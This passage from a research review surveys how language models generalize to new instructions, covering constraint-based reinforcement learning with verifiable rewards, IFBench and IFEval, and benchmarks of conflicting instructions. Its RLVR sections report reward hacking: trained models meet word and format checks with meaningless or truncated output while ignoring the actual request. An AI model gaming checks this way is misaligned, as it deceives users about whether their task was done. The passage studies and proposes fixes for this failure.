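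They used 50,000 training examples each time and varied the number of rules. The table gives accuracy on unseen rules. The depth is the number of levels of operations in the expressions that fit the rule:

| Training rules | Average examples per rule | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 44% | 33% |
| 20 | 2,500 | 49% | 52% |
| 40 | 1,250 | 80% | 58% |

Accuracy improved as the number of rules increased, even though the model was trained on fewer examples of each. The results show no sign of a threshold at several hundred rules. Forty rules were enough for a large improvement, probably because Mistral-7B could already do a good deal of algebra.

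### Specialist and diverse data in a fixed budget

More varied data can help a model that will do one kind of work, though not always. In another algebra experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of specialist rules and other rules added for diversity, and tested the models on more deeply nested expressions than those used for the specialist rules in training. With the proportions of the mixture fixed, increasing the number of added rules from 5 to 40 raised accuracy from 7% to 33% for models trained on 20 specialist rules, and from 6% to 36% for models trained on 40 specialist rules.

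Changing the proportions produced a peak:

| Split of the training data | 20 added rules | 40 added rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1:49 | 16% | 19% |
| 5:45 | 27% | 40% |
| 10:40 | 22% | 26% |

The chart's axis label and caption are inconsistent about which number refers to the specialist data, but the peak is in the middle either way. In the caption's version, the added rules have the smaller share, which fits the results on code better.

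For those results, Zhang and colleagues trained two coding models on 20,000 examples and replaced some of the programming examples with general instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both, for five of the six mixtures:

| Programming examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | CodeQwen, 7 billion |
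|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 10% general data, but the differences are small and the tables give no error margins. Most of DeepSeek-Coder's improvement came from the two versions of HumanEval. Its score rose by 6.1 points on the standard version, or ten of the 164 problems, but fell by 0.3 points on standard MBPP. Replacing half the general examples with reasoning problems raised CodeQwen's best average only from 68.1 to 68.5, and lowered its average in the mixture with 17,000 programming examples.

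Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that DeepSeek-Coder did better with 20,000 mixed examples than with 75,000 programming examples, where it scored 66.4. But the smaller run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the larger run trained all the model's parameters. The comparisons at 75,000 examples are fairer. Replacing 1,000 programming examples with Alpaca examples raised the score from 66.4 to 68.1, while using 7,500 Alpaca examples and 7,500 reasoning problems lowered it to 65.9.

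### Mixtures for a general assistant

The effect of diverse data was much larger on tests of instruction following. Zhang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, coding and logic problems. They then replaced part of it with Alpaca or with OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers to FLAN prompts. These are the scores on IFEval, the benchmark of verifiable constraints:

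| Total examples | Examples replaced | UltraInteract only | With OpenOrca | With Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| 60,000 | 20,000 | 22.0 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 24.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

Using four times as much UltraInteract data did not improve the IFEval score. Replacing part of that data with OpenOrca raised the score by 18 to 25 points. In Han and Huang's study, models trained on full datasets may therefore have done better on IFEval because those datasets were more varied.

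These collections differ in more than variety. OpenOrca beat Alpaca at every size, and either could have helped because its answers resembled what IFEval tests. The benefit was less clear on other abilities. In an average that excludes instruction following, the mixture with OpenOrca led UltraInteract alone by 1.8 points at 20,000 examples but trailed it by 0.4 at 80,000. No single weighting of the scores produces the published averages both with and without instruction following, so the IFEval scores are safer evidence.

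### What carries over to instruction tuning

The numbers themselves do not carry over. They vary too much between experiments:

| Setting | Unit counted | Where results changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, larger network | Hidden vectors | Between 16,384 and 32,768 |
| Regression, smaller network | Hidden vectors | Between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| Unrestricted string rules | Rules | Between 300 and 1,000 |
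| Three restricted families of string rules | Rules | Between 500 and 5,000 |
| Algebra with a pretrained model | Rules | Gradual improvement from 10 to 40 |

The string experiments also test only a narrow kind of held-out task, new tasks of a known type. Every rule calls for the same operation, and only the letters differ. This is like training a model on "replace Monday with Tuesday" and thousands of other replacements, then testing it on "replace tea with coffee". Success doesn't show that the model could follow "delete every second word".

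Zhang and colleagues justify their choice with a result from computer science that any finite computation can be written as a Markov algorithm, an ordered list of string replacements that a machine applies repeatedly. But their models applied one rule once. To run a whole algorithm, a model would have to choose the right rule at each step and make thousands of replacements without a mistake. They acknowledge that handling many rules and replacements would be difficult in practice.

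The small models also started with no knowledge of language. A pretrained model might need far fewer instructions for requests that are common on the web, but more for those that conflict with a familiar task.

In language-model studies, performance improves more smoothly as the number of tasks grows. On Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, the growth is roughly logarithmic. Perhaps each kind of task has its own threshold, and averaging across them smooths out the individual jumps. The late jump in the OPT model's MMLU scores fits this idea, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

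With a fixed amount of data, using more distinct instructions can improve generalization more than using extra examples of the same ones, but the instructions need to differ in kind. One way to make them differ is to vary their verifiable constraints, which later work on reinforcement learning examines. The string experiments support the claim that training on varied instructions enables a model to follow new ones, at least for a single operation. They do not test whether variety stops a model from relying on a proxy that always agreed with the instruction in training.

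### When the instruction and the examples disagree

Real prompts often contain both an instruction and examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses cases where the instruction is unsupported, meaning that pretraining never paired it with the intended task. For example, someone writing in Indian English may use "revert" to mean "reply", while a model has mostly seen the word used in code to mean "undo".

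They start from the idea that a model weighs up possible tasks t according to how well each explains the instruction i and the N examples:

p(t | prompt) ∝ p(t) × p(i | t) × Πₙ p(xₙ, yₙ | t)

This leaves out the factor for the final input. An instruction shared by all the examples contributes once, while every new example adds more evidence. Suppose the instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 4 to 1. Five examples together favour the right task by 1,024 to 1, just enough to outweigh the instruction. But if every example comes with its own misleading instruction that favours the wrong task by 5 to 1, each added example shifts the odds further towards the wrong task.

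If pretraining never paired the instruction with the right task, p(i | t) is zero, and no number of examples could rescue that task. Tong and colleagues therefore assume that the model extends its judgements smoothly to unfamiliar instructions, so the penalty is finite. Under this assumption, the error with one consistent instruction is at most

β e^(−αN) + ε

where α measures how clearly the examples identify the task, β covers effects that don't grow with the number of examples, and ε is the difference between the real model and the ideal one. More examples shrink the first term but not necessarily ε. With varying unsupported instructions, there is no general guarantee of improvement.

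They tested the contrast on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using one fixed addition problem and between 1 and 50 examples. When every example used a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the model's probabilities for the correct digits settled as the number of examples grew. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probabilities kept jumping. This fits the theory, but the test used only one problem, and nobody can check that the pretraining data never paired these signs with addition.

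Examples in a prompt can outweigh its instruction. This helps users whose wording is unusual, but enough examples can also lead a model away from what the instruction normally means. A model can therefore do well on a prompt with examples without having learned to follow its instruction.

The examples must also distinguish the intended task from its alternatives. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul rule out "name the capital". Tong and colleagues tested this with a task that matches countries to sports. With eight ambiguous examples in the prompt, the 235-billion-parameter model was right 20.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% when the eight examples identified the rule more clearly. Examples that distinguish between tasks serve the same purpose in a prompt as they do in training.

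The analysis also covers tasks that are missing from pretraining. In this framework, a model cannot select such a task directly, but it may be able to complete it as a series of familiar steps. Errors add up across the steps, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six-digit addition and other simple operations, then gave it fixed plans for adding seven-digit numbers. Performance was more stable when the plan used only operations the model had practised. When the plan required seven-digit additions along the way, the model did worse than when it was asked for the answer directly. Because the plans were supplied, the experiment tests only whether the model can carry them out.

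Tong and colleagues' ideal model chooses among the tasks in its training data, much like the weighted average in the regression experiments. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers stop behaving this way once they are trained on enough tasks, and can then solve new tasks directly. Tong and colleagues' framework may therefore underestimate models trained on very diverse data. Their main experiments do not vary the number of training tasks, so they cannot show how many a language model would need before this change happens.

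## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning on instructions a program can check

The string-rewriting models learned new versions of a single operation. Researchers can vary ordinary requests in a similar way by adding verifiable constraints, such as "use at most 50 words" or "end every sentence with an emoji", to almost any prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response and the result is the reward.

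In 2025 and 2026, several teams applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to instructions a program can check. Their models became much better at following constraints they had not trained on, but many of those constraints resembled the training ones. The models also often satisfied the constraints while neglecting the rest of the request.

### From a checker to a reward

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took requests from a public instruction-tuning dataset and added one or more constraints to each. Every constraint came with a Python function that checks whether a response satisfies it. For a prompt with n constraints, the reward is

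R = Σᵢ vᵢ mᵢ wᵢ

where vᵢ is the result of checker i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight. If both are 1 for every constraint and each checker returns 1 or 0, the reward is the number of constraints satisfied.

The model learns from these rewards through an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, usually 16 in these experiments.
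2. The checkers score each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the size of each change.

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" with three constraints: write in lowercase, use the word "rivers" exactly twice, and use no full stops. With four responses instead of 16, the results might look like this:

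| Response | Lowercase | "rivers" twice | No full stops | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers wash salt out of rocks, and those rivers carry it to the sea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Rivers carry salt from rocks to the sea. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.63 |
| rivers carry salt from rocks to the sea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| rivers rivers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.82 |

Unlike instruction tuning, this method doesn't need anyone to write example answers. It also penalises a model that ignores the constraints, because the same question with different constraints needs a different response. But no checker tests whether the response answers the question, so a meaningless response that meets the constraints, such as "rivers rivers", gets the same reward as a real answer.

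### IFEval and IFBench

The usual test of how well models follow instructions a program can check was IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 25 constraint templates and about 500 prompts. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to those 25 templates, so they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints and 300 prompts.

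Forty-seven of the 58 constraints are added to real user requests that had not been released publicly. These constraints include using only words whose length is a prime number, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and copying a given span of words from the prompt. The other 11 are complete requests, such as counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

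Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap between the two benchmarks as evidence of overfitting. Overfitting probably explains part of it, but they also chose difficult constraints on purpose. Starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet would be harder than writing in lowercase even if a model had practised both equally, so we can't tell from the gap how much of it is due to unfamiliarity.

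IFBench is no longer as hard for the best models. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues released their training data, so developers can now train on similar constraints. A high score today is therefore weaker evidence that a model can follow unseen constraints than it would have been in mid-2025.

Top scores on IFEval are close to the maximum. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at 95.0%. But the Qwen3.5 model of that size did not always reverse sentiment labels when Farajidizaji and Raina asked it to.

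### Varying the training constraints

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They started from a version that had been through instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

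They report that training raised Tülu 3's IFEval score from 82.4 to 92.2. Its IFBench score rose from 28.9 to 45.9 according to the introduction, or to 44.6 according to the tables. The tables also give 45.9 as the score of a Qwen model, so the introduction may have the wrong figure. The scores of 82.4 and 28.9 belong to the finished Tülu 3, which had its own round of RLVR. Compared with the DPO version that they actually started from, the gains were larger:

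| Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, overall | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

They also ran smaller experiments to find out which kinds of variety helped. In one, they varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. Models trained with a maximum of five or six did better on both benchmarks than those trained with a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Combining constraints may teach a model something that transfers to simpler prompts. But each response to a prompt with six constraints also gets six checks, so these models had more practice at every constraint as well as more varied combinations.

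In another experiment, the team trained on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the IFEval constraints. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as expected, since IFEval tests those constraints. The number made less difference on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints improves generalization, but this experiment only weakly supports that, since adding 20 constraint types had little effect on IFBench scores. The range of constraint counts is also too small to show whether there is a threshold like the one at around 400 string rules.

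They tested the numbers inside constraints separately. For example, one model was trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested on limits between 1 and 20. Models trained on disjoint ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. The models therefore did not fully learn to apply "at most N sentences" to any N, although training on more values of N helped.

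Finally, the team removed one category of IFEval constraints from training at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints hardly changed it. Before RLVR, the DPO model already scored 94.2 on format and 82.9 on case, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length, so it had the least to learn about format and case. The small effect of removing those two categories therefore may not mean that models learn them from other constraints.

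Much of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO appears to have been on familiar constraints. When both started from the same model and used the same prompts and checkers, GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and further DPO scored 79.67. On IFBench, they scored 30.6 and 29.3.

### How new the test constraints were

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the IFTrain and IFBench constraints separate to prevent contamination, but the published lists have a lot in common:

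| IFTrain (training) | IFBench (test) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same constraint |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Repeat the request unchanged | Repeat the request with its first word changed |
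| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of at least five letters |
| Never repeat a word | Repeat no word more than a few times |

Other IFBench constraints, such as using only words of prime length, have no similar constraint in IFTrain, so memorised constraints can't explain the whole gain. Still, for a model trained on IFTrain, IFBench mostly tests new tasks of a known type. Nobody has published separate IFBench gains for constraints with and without a similar one in IFTrain, which would show how far the ability extends.

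Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, found smaller gains with a different mixture that also included IFTrain data. Ordinary RLVR on their 16,000 prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFBench score from 26.2 to 31.6. They then addressed a weakness of the summed reward, which doesn't identify the constraints a response failed. Two responses that each satisfy two of three constraints get the same reward even if they fail different ones.

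Their method, HiR, applies the hindsight idea from goal-conditioned agents. It takes a failed response, deletes the unmet constraints from the prompt, and trains on the result as a success. In the earlier example, the third response fails only because it uses "rivers" once. HiR would give it a reward of 1 under a prompt without that constraint and 0 under the original prompt. A model that ignored the constraints could not fit both rewards, so these pairs are distinguishing cases.

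With HiR, the IFBench score rose to 35.8. Two other small models also gained about 4 points more than with ordinary RLVR. Replaying randomly chosen failures produced about half of the extra gain for Qwen2.5-7B, and choosing them more carefully produced the rest. The experiments don't show whether the contrast between prompts matters more than having more successful examples.

### Satisfying the constraint and neglecting the request

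RLVR improved performance on constraints but lowered scores on other tests. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests, Tülu 3's score fell from 33.5 for the DPO version to 21.3 after RLVR. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the original request, with the constraints removed from the prompt, and it rated the model trained with RLVR lower.

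In an extreme case, a prompt asked for the best price reduction at a flower shop and required five particular words, at least 972 words in total and six highlighted sections. The response repeated the required words over and over and contained no attempt at the calculation.

Some constraints unavoidably lower the quality of an answer, such as requiring that a tiramisu recipe never repeat a word. But the flower-shop constraints left plenty of room for a correct answer.

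The reward here leaves out part of what the user wants, unlike in the CoinRun case of goal misgeneralization, where the reward was correct. Adding more constraints of the same kind would not correct this failure, nor would the minimax regret method, which assumes that the reward is right.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. If V is the reward from the checkers and S the score from the reward model, the final reward is

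- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is zero or negative

Suppose the reward model scores the two sensible lowercase answers about the sea above 7 and the nonsense answer "rivers rivers" below 7. The sensible answers then get rewards of 4 and 3, and "rivers rivers" gets 2.5, so it now ranks below a sensible answer that misses one constraint. Its reward is still above the average of the four responses, 2.375, so training on this group would make it a little more probable.

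With this reward, Tülu 3 reached 31.6 on AlpacaEval, recovering most of the loss, and scored 86.1 on IFEval. Its IFBench score was 30, only 4.5 points above the DPO version, compared with a gain of 19.1 points from the checkers alone. Using this reward thus gave up about three quarters of the improvement on new constraints, though Pyatkin and colleagues present the result as a good balance.

### A remedy that uses the model's own probabilities

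Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe what the checkers leave out in terms of probability. For a request x, constraints c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor is high if the response satisfies the constraints. The checkers measure this factor, and it is the only one ordinary RLVR rewards. The second factor is high if the response is a likely answer to the request without its constraints.

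Rewarding the second factor directly caused a different problem, because the model learned to produce highly predictable text such as repeated phrases. Their method, CALIF, therefore sets a lower and an upper limit. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The original model then calculates how likely each answer is given the request alone, averaged over its tokens. These two values are the limits, and a response in training gets the following reward:

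| Likelihood given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the answer written with constraints | Share of constraints satisfied |
| Between the two answers | The same share, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the answer written without constraints | 0 |

The bonus is small, but GRPO compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt. If all the responses satisfy every constraint and none exceeds the upper limit, their rewards differ only by the bonus.

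Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with ordinary RLVR in five settings, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training prompts used constraints from both IFEval and IFTrain. GPT-5.6 Sol rated answers to the underlying request from 1 to 10:

| Model | IFBench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept about 43% of the gain on IFBench without lowering average quality. On prompts where the original model failed the constraints and the trained model passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and 2.05 with ordinary RLVR. The two methods may have succeeded on different prompts, and CALIF's may have been mainly easier ones, but the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the usual quality loss is avoidable.

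Much larger models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying requests. Given one request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation, which three language models rated 9.33 on average for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but was rated 2.00. The high IFBench scores in 2026 therefore do not show that models can satisfy difficult constraints while doing what the user asked.

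### Requirements that the checkers never covered

If RLVR teaches a general ability to follow instructions, it should also help with requirements that no simple program can check, such as covering a topic or using a particular tone. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIFT* by training Qwen2.5-7B on two datasets, IFTrain and LIFT-Train. LIFT-Train contains prompts for documents with separate requirements for each section. Programs check some requirements, and a language model judges others, including whether a section covers the right content.

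The table gives scores out of 100. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside tests with human-written instructions and more varied requirements:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

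Each dataset produced a large gain on its companion benchmark and little or no gain elsewhere. Training on IFTrain improved IFBench by 16 points but slightly lowered both outside scores. Training on LIFT-Train raised both outside scores by less than a point, too little to be evidence of general improvement. LIFT-Train also raised IFBench by only 0.8 points, compared with 39.9 points on its own benchmark. This makes it more likely that IFTrain's gains on IFBench depend on the similarity between the constraints in the two.

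Training on IFTrain also cut the median length of the model's responses from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. Some responses contained only the required words. LIFT-Train and a version of it with constraints on the whole response, like IFTrain's, did not cause this collapse. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the difference to LIFT-Train's rewards for content, though the two datasets also cover different topics.

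Transfer between the two layouts was greater in LIFT. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 60.4 on tasks with constraints on the whole document. Training only on tasks with separate constraints for each section raised this score to 80.5, and training on both layouts raised it to 89.6. A model can therefore apply much of what it learns from one layout to another when the underlying requirements are similar.

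Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF and ordinary RLVR with the original models on 45 combinations of model and measure from AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and FollowBench, another test with more varied requirements. CALIF did better than the original model in 40 of them, and ordinary RLVR in only 14. The smallest model's pass rate on AdvancedIF fell from 18.1% to 12.4% with ordinary RLVR and rose to 19.3% with CALIF. Training on constraints can make a model worse at other instructions if the reward doesn't account for the request.

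Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, got better results by combining checkers with a model that judged requirements such as style and content. Their 22,000 training prompts averaged 6.2 constraints each, drawn from only five types: length, keywords, format, content and style. With this training, the version of Tülu 3 that had received only instruction tuning rose from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval. It improved on most constraint types, including some outside the five.

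The training prompts were all in English and had only one turn, but the model also improved on a multilingual test with several turns. Its score on the third turn rose from 40.3 to 54.0. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 instead of falling. The model had more room to improve than the DPO version of Tülu 3, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the judge.

Peng and colleagues also trained the same model on the same prompts without the judge, rewarding only the constraints that a program could check. Its score on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraint types, fell from 63 before training to 59, whereas the full method raised it to 72. About 78% of the constraints in these prompts needed a judge, so without one the model's rewards did not depend on whether it followed them.

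### InternBootcamp's 512 tasks

The experiments above vary constraints, while *InternBootcamp* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the number of tasks, using puzzles, algorithms, ciphers and other reasoning problems. For each task, one program generates new problems and another checks the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on random subsets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks from a pool of 704, using the same batch size for each. After the same number of training steps, models trained on more tasks scored higher on a benchmark of 118 tasks.

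Li and colleagues removed individual training problems that also appeared in the benchmark, but they did not exclude the test tasks from training, and they note that task categories may overlap. If the pool contained all 118 test tasks, a random set of 8 training tasks would include about one of them on average, and a set of 512 would include about 86. The improvement could come largely from practising more of the test tasks, so it is weak evidence of generalization to unseen tasks.

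The experiment does show that a mixture of tasks can make reinforcement learning work better. With only eight tasks, the model's responses to a problem were increasingly either all correct or all incorrect. They then received equal rewards, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from, and the researchers stopped training after 300 steps. The model also failed to improve on three tasks when trained on each alone, but improved on them after about 300 steps of training on a mixture of 512 tasks.

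Results on other benchmarks better show what transfers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on more than 1,000 tasks, which raised its score on their own benchmark from 24.4 to 46.9. Its average on nine outside benchmarks rose only from 42.3 to 43.0, even though two of the nine had also supplied training tasks. A different 32-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on long worked solutions, improved from 52.5 to 56.9 on the same nine. The benefit of training on many tasks may therefore depend on what the model has already learned, but neither experiment tested how the number of tasks affects scores on the outside benchmarks.

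## 2022 to 2026: where models give the familiar answer instead of the requested one

A conflicting instruction is a harder test than a word limit because it makes the usual answer wrong. A model can usually meet a word limit without changing its answer. Researchers can create a conflict by keeping the input and changing the instruction, as with the reversed film reviews. For example, a question might ask for the capital of France and offer Paris, Lyon, Nice and Lille, with an instruction to choose a wrong option. A model that chooses Paris has given the familiar-task default.

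The largest Qwen3.5 model also usually followed conflicting instructions on other tasks, while the smallest usually ignored them. It is easier to detect the failure with these tests than to explain it.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a contest they ran to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. Several winning tasks set an instruction against something familiar:

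- **Resisting Correction:** repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors".
- **Memo Trap:** write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently.
- **Redefine:** answer a question using a new definition, such as π = 462.
- **Pattern Match Suppression:** continue a repetitive text in a way that breaks the pattern.

Crowd workers agreed with the expected answer on every example they checked from these four tasks, so the instructions were clear to people. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on text they learned in pretraining, and so less on the prompt. Most of the models they tested had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source of familiar answers.

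The decline often reversed in even larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose as models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, all the tasks showed either this pattern or a flat trend.

### Instructions that reverse the conventions of training data

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) identifies conventions that example responses follow in widely used instruction-tuning datasets, such as adding comments to code and answering questions correctly. Its benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against these conventions in eight ways. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and experts reviewed the results.

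The table gives English scores, in percent, for OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting and for two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The "thinking" version writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Type | Example | o3-high | Qwen3, thinking | Qwen3, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
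| Intentional flaws | "The first sentence must have one typo" | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments; unconventional formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 72.6 | 64.3 | 40.4 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Answer ten easy questions, but only five correctly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Misleading resemblance to a standard problem | Two runners with different speeds finish a 400-metre path. How far did each run? | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
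| Instructions that change midway | Several questions, each withdrawn except the last | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Answers from a false text | A passage says H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. According to it, who did? | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| All English questions | | 75.66 | 54.22 | 40.28 |

One row combines two types because their published labels conflict. The dataset description lists 99 English questions that ask for code without comments and 41 that ask for unconventional formatting, but the overall scores add up only if those two numbers are swapped. One of the published tables probably has the labels reversed.

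These are 2025 models, and o3-high had the best English score of the 22 tested. The non-thinking version of Qwen3 ranked fifth on IFEval, the benchmark of ordinary verifiable constraints, but fifteenth on the reversed instructions.

The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 14 points higher than the non-thinking version in English and 27 points higher in Chinese. The two versions may differ in their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. But Doubao-Seed-1.6, a single model whose thinking can be switched on and off, also did better with thinking on in both languages.

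Question correction is the clear exception. With thinking, the large Qwen3 model's score fell from 34.81 to 5.93, or from about 16 of the 45 English questions to about three. A smaller Qwen3 model's score fell from 27.04 to 11.11. Thinking also lowered both models' scores on the Chinese questions.

These questions are unusual because they contain no instruction to reject the options. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must find their total for 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A model that picks the nearest option might be following the user's apparent intent. On a similar question, Claude 4 Opus worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noted that 75 was not an option, and chose 45 anyway.

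A language model judges the responses. At first, its verdicts matched scores verified by human experts 88% of the time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues raised this to 98% by choosing the best judge for each type of instruction and improving the judges' prompts. If they tuned and measured the judges on the same responses, accuracy on new responses is probably lower. But the judges would have to be much less accurate to explain a 14-point difference between models.

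Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to fine-tuning data, in which annotators nearly always write correct, tidy answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which would have required comparing models before and after fine-tuning, or changing the data and training again. Deliberate errors and uncorrected misprints are probably rare in pretraining text too, and models without fine-tuning failed in similar ways on the Inverse Scaling tasks.

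They also sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Four of the five models tested this way scored around 90 or higher, which suggests that the models can do most of the tasks. But sampling more responses gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it had a 2% chance of passing each bad response, independently each time, it would have a 48% chance of passing at least one of 32 bad responses.

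### Wrong options, opposite labels and doubled answers

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on both the ordinary and the altered version of each task, whereas Inverse IFEval does not test the ordinary version. The altered versions asked models to give the opposite sentiment, choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and return twice the answer to maths problems. Each task used three datasets.

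Write y for the correct answer to the ordinary task, ŷₛ for the model's answer under the standard instruction and ŷₙ for its answer under the conflicting one. Then

Instruction-Following Failure Rate = P(ŷₙ = y | ŷₛ = y)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the standard instruction. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the correct one for 60 of those 80. Its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%, because the 20 questions it originally got wrong are excluded.

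These are the failure rates on five of the nine datasets, in percent:

| Model size (parameters) | RACE-Middle, wrong option | ARC-Challenge, wrong option | Financial news, opposite sentiment | ASDiv, doubled answer | MultiArith, doubled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 97.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 29.7 | 19.9 |
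| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 57.3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 17.7 |

On RACE-Middle, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the rate fell from 95.72% for the smallest model to 4.15% for the largest. The smallest model could often do the task, answering 70% of the questions correctly under the standard instruction, but it hardly ever changed its answer.

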